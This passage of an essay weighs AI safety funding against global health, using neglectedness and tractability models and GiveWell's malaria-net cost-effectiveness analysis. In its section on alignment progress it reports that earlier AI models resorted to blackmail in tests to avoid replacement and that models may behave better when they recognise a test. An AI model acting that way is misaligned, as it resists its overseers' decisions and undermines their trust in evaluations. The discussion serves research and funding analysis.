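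*R* counts only the resources that go into solving the problem, so the formula does not include the ratio of capability spending to safety spending, which people often cite as a measure of neglect. Capability spending affects *k*, because it can make the danger larger or bring it closer. It also indicates how quickly companies could increase *R* if they chose to. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving customers' computing power to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial danger is smaller, the probability falls from 25% to 14%. These results depend on the returns to safety research, which a donor would most like to know but which Gan had to assume.

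### What the growth does to the next dollar

The table shows the value of another dollar after funding grows sixfold or two-hundredfold, as a share of its earlier value and with *k* unchanged. The sixfold rise matches Coefficient Giving's growth from 2024 to 2026. The two-hundredfold rise is roughly the growth in donations to AI safety from $9 million in 2017, as estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, to the $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

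| η | Total progress | After a sixfold rise | After a two-hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows in a straight line | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | grows with the square root | 41% | 7% |
| 1 | grows with the logarithm | 17% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | approaches a ceiling | 7% | 0.04% |

The choice of η changes the answer about sixfold over two years and two-hundredfold over nine, so a donor who relies on old arguments for AI safety is relying heavily on a value of η that nobody has measured. On 80,000 Hours' scale, $1.85 billion gives AI safety a neglectedness score of 3.5, down from 8 in 2017. In the earlier comparison with lead exposure, that drop alone turns AI's 3.8-point advantage into a deficit of about 0.7. Counting the new money for lead exposure as well puts AI ahead by about half a point.

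Applied to the whole field, the sixfold column exaggerates the fall, because *R* is total spending and the column uses only one funder's budget. Suppose everyone else, companies included, spent $500 million in both 2024 and 2026. Coefficient Giving's growth would then have raised the total from $668 million to $1.5 billion, and with η at 1 the next dollar would have 45% of its 2024 value instead of 17%. In fact, other funders have also grown quickly, so the size of the fall depends on 2024 figures that nobody has collected on the same basis.

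The growth in spending also overstates the growth in work. Some of the 2026 commitments cover two or three years, and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to offer higher salaries, so some of the money attracts more talent and some pays more for the same talent. And if research builds on everything done before, the relevant *R* is the accumulated total. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, guesses that philanthropists had put less than $5 billion into AI safety by the middle of 2026. Another billion would raise that total by at least a fifth, a much smaller increase than sixfold.

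A field may run short of money and people at different times. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a reader suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. Under this formula, if funding rises sixfold while the number of capable people doubles, another dollar adds 42% less to effective resources than before, and another person adds 73% more. A donor could therefore conclude that the field had become more crowded, while a career adviser could conclude that it had become less so.

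The value of *k* has also changed. To offset a sixfold rise in *R*, *k* would have to grow 2.4-fold if η is 0.5, sixfold if η is 1, and nearly fifteenfold if η is 1.5. Better research tools are one way *k* could grow. Coefficient Giving's staff concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI systems had made experimental safety work more tractable. Researchers can't run experiments on deceptive behaviour, for example, until they have models capable of it. The staff also concluded that funding and talent had replaced useful research directions as the main constraint.

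Nearer deadlines can also change *k*. If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, today's work is more likely to affect the period of danger, and money saved for later may come too late. But a short deadline also rules out slow research and leaves less time to train people, so *k* rises for some projects and falls for others. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, since organisations need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason for a donor to give soon, but it doesn't show that a dollar given in 2026 is worth more than one given in 2024, since by the same reasoning the earlier dollar was worth more.

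Coefficient Giving takes its growth as a sign that it is finding many good opportunities, and it still expects to turn down good proposals. This is some evidence that returns have not collapsed. However, the funder also sped up its approvals, which weakens this evidence because spending would have risen even if the average project had become somewhat worse.

### When a small budget is a bad sign

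The argument so far has held *k* fixed, but donors don't hand out money at random. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* examines what happens when they choose well. Suppose two problems have logarithmic returns, one with a *k* of 50 and the other with a *k* of 10. Donors who know this and share your values will put five times as much into the first, say $50 million against $10 million, and the next dollar will then do the same good in both. If you can see the budgets but can't tell the problems apart, you will think the next dollar does five times as much good in the smaller field. A problem may also have no funding because it is hopeless.

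The essay recommends looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, such as a difference in values. Someone who cares more about future generations than most donors do can expect those donors to underfund work that benefits future generations, no matter how well informed they are.

In 2015, AI safety's small budget was weak evidence about whether the work was any good, because few philanthropists thought seriously about the risk and most gave little weight to the far future. This is much less true of individual AI safety projects in 2026. Coefficient Giving, Longview and other funders have overlapping goals and specialist staff, and a proposal that all of them have declined is not promising just because it has no money. 80,000 Hours warns prospective grantmakers about this sort of adverse selection, though it also thinks many good projects go unfunded because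 nobody has had time to look at them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year.

### The dispute over the heuristic

Trevor Levin has called neglectedness "a disaster for EA", while admitting that this was hyperbole. In a post on the EA Forum, Levin describes often hearing "but that's not neglected" as a reason not to do something, when a closer look at the existing work could have settled the question. A large budget suggests that others have already taken the best opportunities, but they may have spent the money badly. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Coefficient Giving still found protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize. Levin would drop neglectedness as a criterion and ask directly how important a problem is and how tractable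 it is at the current margin.

*Against neglectedness* makes the same complaint about climate change. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem listed the US government's spending of $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on it. The essay compares this to an entrepreneur avoiding a market because investors have put money into it. It adds that returns should diminish more slowly in larger problems, so a budget that would fund nearly all the useful work against one parasitic disease might barely make a start on global governance. A crowded field may also be badly run. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, the author counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming. 80,000 Hours replied that such points probably narrow the gap in priority between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order, and that its overall view already allowed for them.

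*Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) goes further and cites the abolition of slavery as a success of mass mobilisation. The example is a fair reason not to avoid popular movements, but it doesn't show how much one more abolitionist achieved when the movement already had many, which is the effect that neglectedness concerns.

Levin's critics had a better defence of the criterion. One pointed out that every neglected field lies inside a crowded one, so finding good projects within American politics or science doesn't count against it. The grants succeeded because someone found the part that others weren't already funding. Another gave the example of polling the public about AI safety. If many think tanks and funders were already eager to do it, the polling would be important and tractable, but a new donor would add nothing because it would happen anyway. Levin conceded that whether someone else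 will do the work "seems quite relevant".

Separating the two uses of "neglectedness", as one of Šimčikas's readers proposed, resolves much of the disagreement. People use the term informally to rule causes out, and 80,000 Hours used it formally to score them. There is a good case for using it as a first filter, because budgets are fairly easy to look up and range from under $1 million to over $100 billion. Even with η at only 0.5, that spread would make a dollar in the smallest field over 300 times as valuable as one in the largest, other things being equal. Levin accepts that the heuristic may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes.

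Neglectedness is a poor way to judge a cause that people have already studied, because they can examine the actual projects and learn more from them than from the size of the field. AI safety easily counted as neglected when it had $9 million a year. Now that it has nearly $2 billion, only something narrower can count as neglected. For example, according to one reply to Levin, information security across the American government already got plenty of attention, but security standards for the data centres that train the most advanced models did not.

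## Estimating tractability without a track record

A funder can look up how much a field spends, but not how much of the problem more spending would solve. Trials and years of distribution give a good estimate for malaria nets. Nobody has built an AI system far more capable than people and kept it aligned, meaning it reliably does what its makers intend. AI safety therefore has no past success rate, and estimates of its tractability rest on assumptions about ignorance, comparisons with other research, or expert judgment.

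### A model of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts with a simple model in which a problem has a difficulty *D*, measured in dollars. Spending *D* solves the whole problem, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. A rough test of this ignorance is that, for any amount *X*, you would put at most a 30% chance on *D* lying between *X* and 10*X*.

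Cotton-Barratt suggests a log-uniform prior for these problems, which gives every tenfold range of costs the same probability. If the cost lies between *x* and *y*, then:

chance that a total of *z* solves the problem = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Now suppose people have spent *z* and would have noticed a solution. *D* must then be larger than *z*, so only the range from *z* to *y* remains:

chance that the next doubling succeeds = ln 2 / ln(*y*/*z*)

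Suppose the cost of solving a problem, *D*, is between $10 million and $10 trillion, and each of the six tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain it. If the world has spent $1 billion without success, the first two steps are ruled out and the other four each have a one-in-four chance. Another $1 billion would double total spending, which covers 0.30 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so it would solve the problem with a probability of 0.30 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%. This estimate no longer depends on the $10 million lower bound, because spending has already passed it.

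The upper bound is a guess, and some problems can't be solved with any amount of money. The table shows how the choice of upper bound and the possibility that the problem is impossible affect the chance that the next doubling of spending succeeds, after $1 billion has been spent without success. The last two columns assume that, before any work began, the donor thought the problem was 50% or 90% likely to be impossible.

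| Upper bound on cost | Certainly solvable | 50% likely impossible | 90% likely impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 15% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| $10 trillion | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| $1 quadrillion | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Raising the upper bound ten-thousandfold only divides the first column by three, because the bound enters through a logarithm. Doubt about whether a solution exists matters much more, and it should grow as attempts fail. With the $10 trillion bound, a donor who began by thinking the problem 50% likely to be impossible should raise that to 60% if the first $1 billion doesn't solve it. Some people already think alignment is impossible, as the title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shows.

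Oddly, if the problem is certainly solvable, each failure in this model makes the next doubling look more promising, because the upper bound gets closer. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound and gives every doubling the same chance of success however many have failed. But the Pareto distribution rules out impossible problems, and a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* on the forum LessWrong doubted there was any reason to expect real problems to follow it.

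To convert a probability into a value, Cotton-Barratt assumes that others will keep working on the problem, so extra money mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. The benefit per dollar is then roughly *B* × *p* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)), where *B* is the annual benefit of a solution, *R* is annual spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt tried a benefit of $1 trillion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level, which gives $22 of benefit per dollar.

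Alignment differs because a solution that arrives after the dangerous systems may be useless, so the relevant quantity is the chance of finishing in time. Suppose the field has spent $5 billion, will spend another $10 billion before the deadline, and would need at most $10 trillion in total. The chance of success is then ln(15/5) / ln(10,000/5), or 14.5%. Spending an extra $1 billion before the deadline raises it to 15.3%.

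I wouldn't rely on those figures, because the model fits alignment less well than fusion. Everyone would notice a cheap fusion reactor, but an alignment method that works on today's AI may fail on a much more capable system, so researchers could have a solution without knowing it or wrongly think they have one. Partial success may also be worth a lot, and better research tools can lower *D*, which the model holds fixed.

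### Does tractability vary much between causes?

If returns are roughly logarithmic, tractability should vary much less than importance. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved with the next doubling, and few important problems are that easy.

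Under the log-uniform model, for a solvable problem to have only a 1% chance of being solved with each doubling of spending, its possible cost would have to range up to 10³⁰ times what people have already spent.

This makes 80,000 Hours' 2017 score for AI risk look pessimistic. Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. If the field had spent $20 million in total by then, the $10 trillion prior gives about 5% for the next doubling. (The comparison is loose because Wiblin meant doubling the annual effort.) One way to get 1% is to assume about an 80% chance that no amount of work in the range would succeed. But Wiblin also wrote in the profile that humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort. The low score makes more sense if he thought that success was not yet within reach, or that research alone would remove only part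 of the risk.

Kwa allows for exceptions: problems that are impossible in theory, problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. A reader gave COVID vaccination as an example of the last kind, since increasing funding from $100 billion to $200 billion might have vaccinated billions of people, but increasing it from $1 million to $2 million would not have. Another reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem. If the institute is right, alignment is one of the exceptions, and Kwa's argument can't settle how tractable it is.

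### Comparisons, surveys and smaller steps

Researchers can also estimate tractability from how similar problems turned out. Kwa cites evidence that mathematicians proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, which suggests logarithmic returns. In medicine, researchers can use past vaccines and treatments as comparisons. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt's guide to this work, describes Max Dalton's estimate that well-targeted research on neglected diseases could beat the best direct health programmes.

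Estimates of alignment's tractability depend largely on which past problem it is compared to. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in computer science. A steam engine can be developed by trial and error. Apollo needed an enormous organised effort, but the engineers could tell whether a rocket worked. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the evidence so far does not rule out Apollo-level difficulty. A donor who agrees might fund more work than one who expects alignment to be about as hard as the steam engine, even though each dollar would solve less of the problem.

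Funders can also ask specialists to estimate tractability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) collected ratings from 53 researchers, who each rated some of 105 research areas for importance and tractability on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that spending another $10 million on the area over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Each area's "promise" was the product of its two average ratings.

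All but one of the respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. That is encouraging, but the survey mostly invited people who had published in these areas, and only about one in ten took part. The top-ranked area, how abilities emerge as models grow, was ranked on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. A five-point scale also can't express a hundredfold difference. Because the tractability question asked about *measurable* advances, it may have favoured research on measurement, and six of the top ten areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

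Tractability scores also depend on the fixed sum of money. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and eliciting latent knowledge from models. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes over several years, so the low scores may not apply to a funder with $500 million. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 20 experts, ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, so readers can see where the two differ.

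Small errors compound when an estimate splits the problem into steps, even though splitting looks more rigorous. If success takes five independent steps, an 80% chance of completing each gives a 33% chance overall, and a 90% chance gives 59%. The steps are also rarely independent. *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to these estimates, recommends avoiding complicated "spindly" models and checking the result with a completely different method. Cotton-Barratt adds that one step may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case finishing the others is little evidence of how close the solution is.

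Hubinger's forecasts show how this might happen with alignment. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from goals that a model picks up in its initial training on text, 10–15% from later training that brings out a malign character, and 20–25% from training models to pursue long-term goals in the world. Almost two years later, the first estimate had fallen to 1–5%, but Hubinger still considered the third risk the most worrying and thought developers had barely encountered it. If the three risks don't overlap, the drop in the first estimate lowered the total by only about a tenth.

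### How funders' views of AI safety changed

In 2015, AI risk looked hard to make progress on. In its first report on the subject, Open Philanthropy had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. A year later, Karnofsky wrote that tractability had long been the "biggest reservation" about the cause, and that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile".

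Karnofsky had previously thought that the methods behind transformative AI would be too different from current ones for early research to matter. That view changed after Karnofsky came to see at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and learned from researchers about technical problems that seemed worth working on whenever it arrived. Even if the research itself proved useless, it might train people who would do useful work later.

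That fallback, field growth, was easier to measure than safety. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey said of Open Philanthropy's strategy that field growth "at least gives us something to measure and track". But a count of researchers measures effort, and it would be the same if the new researchers were making no progress.

80,000 Hours called the problem "moderately tractable" in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), mostly because the field was young and had many avenues left to explore. AI researchers in general were less keen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 57% of respondents considered alignment harder than other problems in AI. Most considered it very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those problems.

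Coefficient Giving had firmer grounds for its judgment in early 2025 that better models had made experimental safety work more tractable, since researchers could now study misbehaviour in real systems. It acted on that judgment by making more than 200 technical safety grants that year. Easier experiments produce more findings per dollar, but they remove more risk per dollar only if the findings carry over to far more capable systems.

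### Evidence for and against progress on alignment

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic tests its models with an auditing agent, an AI that puts the model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, while another AI judges how the model behaves. Models released in late 2025 did much better than those from May of that year. Some earlier models had resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, but a modest amount of extra training data cut this kind of behaviour to almost nothing on the company's tests.

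Leike was assessing Anthropic's own products, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Leike thinks this played only a minor part, because removing training data that had made one model more suspicious of tests also improved its behaviour. A larger limitation of this evidence is that it comes from models whose actions people can still read and understand. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" and reports little progress on tasks that are hard to grade, despite months of research. Hubinger agrees that the hard part begins when models do things that people can't check.

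Leike proposes building an AI as good as people at alignment research, making sure it is trustworthy, and having it work out how to align its successors. Late in 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which makes the tools worth as much as 11–33% more staff on a team without them. That gain was useful but small compared with the growth in Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, which more than tripled that year. The tools have improved since. A reader of Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

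According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed good enough, and David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered an estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Good news about AI risk doesn't necessarily make AI safety a better place to give. Dalrymple's revised estimate of the risk is about a seventh of the earlier one. The next dollar therefore does less good than it seemed to before, unless doubling the effort now removes about seven times as large a share of the remaining risk.

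Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has said that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer reports that he thinks political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, also thinks safe AI is possible, but he thinks companies won't build it without regulation. If they are right, a tractability score that covers only technical research leaves out much of what determines the outcome.

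### Work that makes matters worse

80,000 Hours' tractability scale runs from solving all of a problem down to solving a tiny share of it. The scale is logarithmic, so it cannot represent the negative values needed for work that makes the problem worse.

Well-meant work on AI risk can easily backfire. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that publicity about the risks was feeding inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. Wiblin warned that telling governments how much power AI might give them could start an arms race. Technical work can also backfire. Leike notes that a model that is easy to steer towards good behaviour is also easy to make malicious. And if training removes only the misbehaviour that tests can detect, a company may release a dangerous model with more confidence.

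A reader of Kwa's essay cited a comment by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving that almost all the AI governance projects he looks into seem as likely to do harm as good. Suppose half of all projects lower the risk by one unit and the other half raise it by one unit. Funding them at random achieves nothing on average. A grantmaker who picks a helpful project 60% of the time lowers the risk by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per grant. An evaluator who ignored the harmful projects would expect one unit per grant, five times as much.

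People who try to reduce a risk should succeed more often than they increase it. This is a reasonable presumption for research whose results others can check, but a weaker one for publicity and lobbying, where the effect depends on how governments and rival companies react. Even if most projects help, their combined effect may not be positive. If one project in ten does nine times as much harm as each of the others does good, the net effect is zero.

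## Cost-effectiveness analysis, from public health to AI risk

The three-factor formula estimates the good done by another dollar indirectly, from the size of a problem and the size of its budget. Cost-effectiveness analysis instead traces the effects of a grant, first to the people it reaches and then to the harm it prevents. Health economists have used this method for decades, and charity evaluators adopted it from them before anyone applied it to AI risk.

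### How public health sets priorities

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A guide to the calculations, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability. Each year lived with an illness or disability is multiplied by a weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). A child who dies at two and would otherwise have lived another 60 years accounts for 60 DALYs. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 accounts for two. QALYs count health gained instead of health lost, so gaining one QALY is roughly the same as averting one DALY.

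Many analysts also give later years less weight than earlier ones. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a study of monitors that track patients' oxygen during surgery, discounts future years by 3% annually and credits each avoided death with 15.5 DALYs. At that rate, the child's 60 lost years count as about 28. Two studies that agree on how well a programme works can therefore report benefits that differ twofold if only one of them discounts.

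The latest Global Burden of Disease study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, uses more than 120,000 data sources to estimate the DALYs lost to each disease and type of injury. These totals measure the importance of each problem. To estimate what spending achieves, analysts divide the cost of an intervention by the DALYs it averts and rank the results in a league table. The best-known tables come from Disease Control Priorities, a long-running project on health spending in poorer countries. *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness* (Horton, Gelband and colleagues, 2017) updated the earlier rankings with 149 studies. The estimates vary widely. *Are current preventive chemotherapy strategies for controlling and eliminating neglected tropical diseases cost-effective?*, a review of mass drug treatment,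 cites $61–94 per DALY averted for malaria nets in three African settings and $3–133 for drugs against two diseases caused by parasitic worms.

A health service then needs a threshold, the most it will pay for a year of healthy life. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the National Health Service should fund. NICE now uses a standard threshold of £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000–£30,000. It expects the change to add three to five medicines a year. For ultra-rare diseases, it accepts £100,000–£300,000. Even the standard range is several hundred times what the nets cost per DALY, which is the main reason GiveWell looks for programmes in poor countries.

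In principle, a threshold should reflect what the same money would achieve elsewhere. If the health service pays £30,000 for a QALY by cutting care that produced one for £15,000, patients lose two QALYs for each one gained. The government instead agreed to NICE's new range as part of a trade deal with the United States. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, an analysis by a British health economics institute, examines whether any evidence supported the range.

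The World Health Organization's WHO-CHOICE programme used to count an intervention in a poorer country as cost-effective if averting a DALY cost less than three times the country's GDP per person. According to *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions*, a review of work on river blindness, experts now consider this threshold too high, and recent analyses favour less than half of GDP per person in low-income countries. The third edition of Disease Control Priorities used $200 per DALY averted. In a country with a GDP of $800 per person, the three thresholds would be $2,400, $400 and $200. Far more interventions would qualify under the first than such a country could afford, so its health ministry would still have to choose among them.

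Research proposals are harder to rank by cost per DALY, because nobody knows what the research will find. Many health bodies use a scoring method that the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) devised in the 2000s. Experts judge each proposal on whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could remove, and whether the benefits would be fairly shared. They answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and the average is the score. A proposal with full marks on four criteria and zero for delivery gets 80%, even though a treatment that nobody can deliver prevents no disease. Because scores stop at 100%, they also can't show that one proposal is a hundred times better than another. The survey in which AI safety researchers rated research areas from 1 to 5 had the same limitation.

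### GiveWell's model, step by step

GiveWell (2026) explains its reasoning for a $9.6 million grant to distribute nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The last column shows how the final result would change if one input were set to GiveWell's 25th or 75th percentile estimate and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Best guess | Running result | Final result if this input changes |
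|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | 400,000 children | 13x–21x |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 300,000 extra children | 14x–18x |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | – | 11x–21x |
| Yearly malaria death rate under five | 1.1% | – | 6x–25x |
| Cut in malaria deaths from nets | 50% | 2,500 deaths averted, or $3,800 each | 13x–19x |
| Value of those deaths averted | – | 9x | – |
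| Deaths averted at older ages, and higher incomes later in life | 38% of the total | 14x | – |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +53% | 22x | 15x–17x |
| Doubts about the charity's delivery | −25% | 16x | 11x–21x |
| Effects on other funders' spending | about −5% | 16x | 15x–16x |

The "x" figures are multiples of a benchmark. To compare deaths with income, GiveWell assigns one unit of value to doubling a poor person's consumption for a year. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), in which ITN means a net and has nothing to do with the three-factor framework, gives 116 units to averting the death of a child under five and 73 to averting a later one. At $3,800 per death, 116 units come to about 0.03 units per dollar. The benchmark is 0.003, the value of giving cash to someone living on $2.15 a day, so the children's deaths alone make the grant roughly ten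 times as good. (GiveWell's unrounded inputs give 9x.)

The $24 at the top of the table comes from a similar calculation. In GiveWell's 2023 example for Uganda, it cost $4.25 to deliver a net, people used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each, and 17% of the population was under five. Dividing the cost by the other three numbers gives about $22 per child.

GiveWell funds a programme only if it clears a cost-effectiveness bar, which depends partly on how much money GiveWell expects to have (GiveWell, 2026). The bar was 8 times GiveWell's benchmark in November 2025 and has been 6 times since May 2026, because larger donations let GiveWell fund good programmes that it previously had to turn down. Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health in 2026, from about 2,000 to about 1,000 times a different benchmark. Unlike NICE's new range, a bar set this way approximates what the last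 dollar achieves.

GiveWell used to describe its benchmark as the value of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, but new research has led it to rate those transfers at three to four times the benchmark. A programme that just clears the 6x bar is therefore only 1.5 to 2 times as good as giving people cash.

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and says nobody should take them literally. It uses them mainly to judge whether a grant clears its funding bar, and less to rank the grants that do. GiveWell's best guess for the $276 million net grant it made in May 2026 is 16x, but the 25th-to-75th percentile range runs from 5.4x to 20.8x, so the low end falls just short of the bar.

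Researchers can also check these estimates against what happened. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how staff compared households on either side of provincial borders where only one province had recently received nets. Fewer children died where the nets were newer, and the difference was broadly in line with earlier predictions. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results in August.

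### When the effect size is a guess about probabilities

The same arithmetic works for AI risk:

expected deaths averted per dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × deaths if it happens ÷ cost

The second factor corresponds to the 50% in the nets table. GiveWell starts from randomised trials in which nets reduced malaria cases by 45%, then adjusts for things like mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. There are no such trials for AI safety.

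Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 3% and a $100 million research programme removes a thousandth of that risk. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, which is one of several ways to convert the risk into lives, the programme averts 240,000 expected deaths at about $420 each. That makes it about nine times as cost-effective as nets. If it removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, each death averted costs about $42,000, and nets are about eleven times as cost-effective. The programme matches nets if it removes about one part in 10,000, and nobody has the evidence to tell whether a given programme would remove more or less than that.

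Public health estimates can also have a wide range for one input. GiveWell's range for malaria deaths in Ituri, for example, spans a factor of four. But further surveys can narrow that range, and the cost-effectiveness estimate would have to be too high by a factor of nearly three before the grant fell below GiveWell's funding bar. With AI, the plausible range includes values that would make the spending highly cost-effective and values that would make it a waste of money.

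### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a tool that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects in DALYs averted per $1,000. Users enter a range of possible values for each input. The tool then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. The output is a distribution of results instead of a single number.

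Under the default settings, a very large project on AI misalignment had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it reduced the risk and a 30% chance that it increased it, with each harmful outcome 30% as large as a helpful one. In 150,000 runs, the project would help in about 2,800 and do harm in about 1,200. The harm cancels 13% of the expected benefit. If harmful outcomes were as large as helpful ones, it would cancel 43%.

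Those steps determine only whether the project changes the risk. The model then randomly chooses whether a catastrophe happens, how long humanity would otherwise have survived, and, if the user allows a long future, how fast people spread through space. Usually the project makes no difference, because the catastrophe would not have happened even without it or happens despite it. The project above that removes a thousandth of a 3% risk when it works would prevent a catastrophe in about one of every 1.8 million runs, so a batch of 150,000 would probably contain no run in which it does.

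In Rethink Priorities' model, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value, given a long future and inputs the organization found plausible. But estimates based on 150,000 runs were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and they stabilized only after billions of runs. The inputs that mattered most were the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space. Nearly all the value came from extreme combinations of inputs, which was also true of ordinary projects to a lesser extent. The model also rated the best animal welfare projects well above the leading global health charities.

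Rethink Priorities warned against using the tool for definitive comparisons. Someone who knows nothing about an input has no good way to choose the ends of its range, and the extremes account for much of the estimated value. The model also draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity expands fastest, AI safety work could be massively harmful on average, and nobody has studied such correlations closely. Finally, a simulation does not account for the possibility that the model itself omits something.

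Readers criticized the model's defaults, including its 1,000-year time horizon. One reader thought this far too short for anyone who cares about the long-term future and several times too long for anyone who doesn't. A developer called it a compromise. Another reader thought the defaults undervalued the far future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, though part of that complaint was that the model ignores the long-run effects of helping people today. Rethink Priorities replied that the defaults were a starting point and that users could change most of them. It also accepted that its templates should not have assumed that a large AI project was more likely to fail than a small one.

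The tool is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for ranking causes. A donor may learn from it that the argument for AI safety depends on the speed of space colonisation, but this helps very little in choosing which AI safety project to fund.

### Why high estimates are usually too high

In 2011, GiveWell found that spreadsheet errors had led the second edition of Disease Control Priorities to list treatment for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY averted, about a hundredth of the corrected figure. An error that overstated the cost would have attracted less notice, because readers of cost-effectiveness rankings look at the top entries.

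Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one probably ranks first partly by luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a hundred projects are all exactly as good as the benchmark, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be around 300 times the benchmark. If estimates are typically off by a factor of only about 1.6, as in a field with good evidence, the highest will be around 3 times the benchmark. A donor who picks the highest estimate from both groups will almost always pick a project from the field with weaker evidence.

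Karnofsky had made a related argument in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). An estimate is evidence, and a donor should combine it with a prior, meaning what they would have believed about a project of that kind without it. The rougher the estimate, the closer the donor should stay to the prior. If both have a bell-shaped distribution, the weight on the estimate is:

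weight = (spread of prior)² / [(spread of prior)² + (error of estimate)²]

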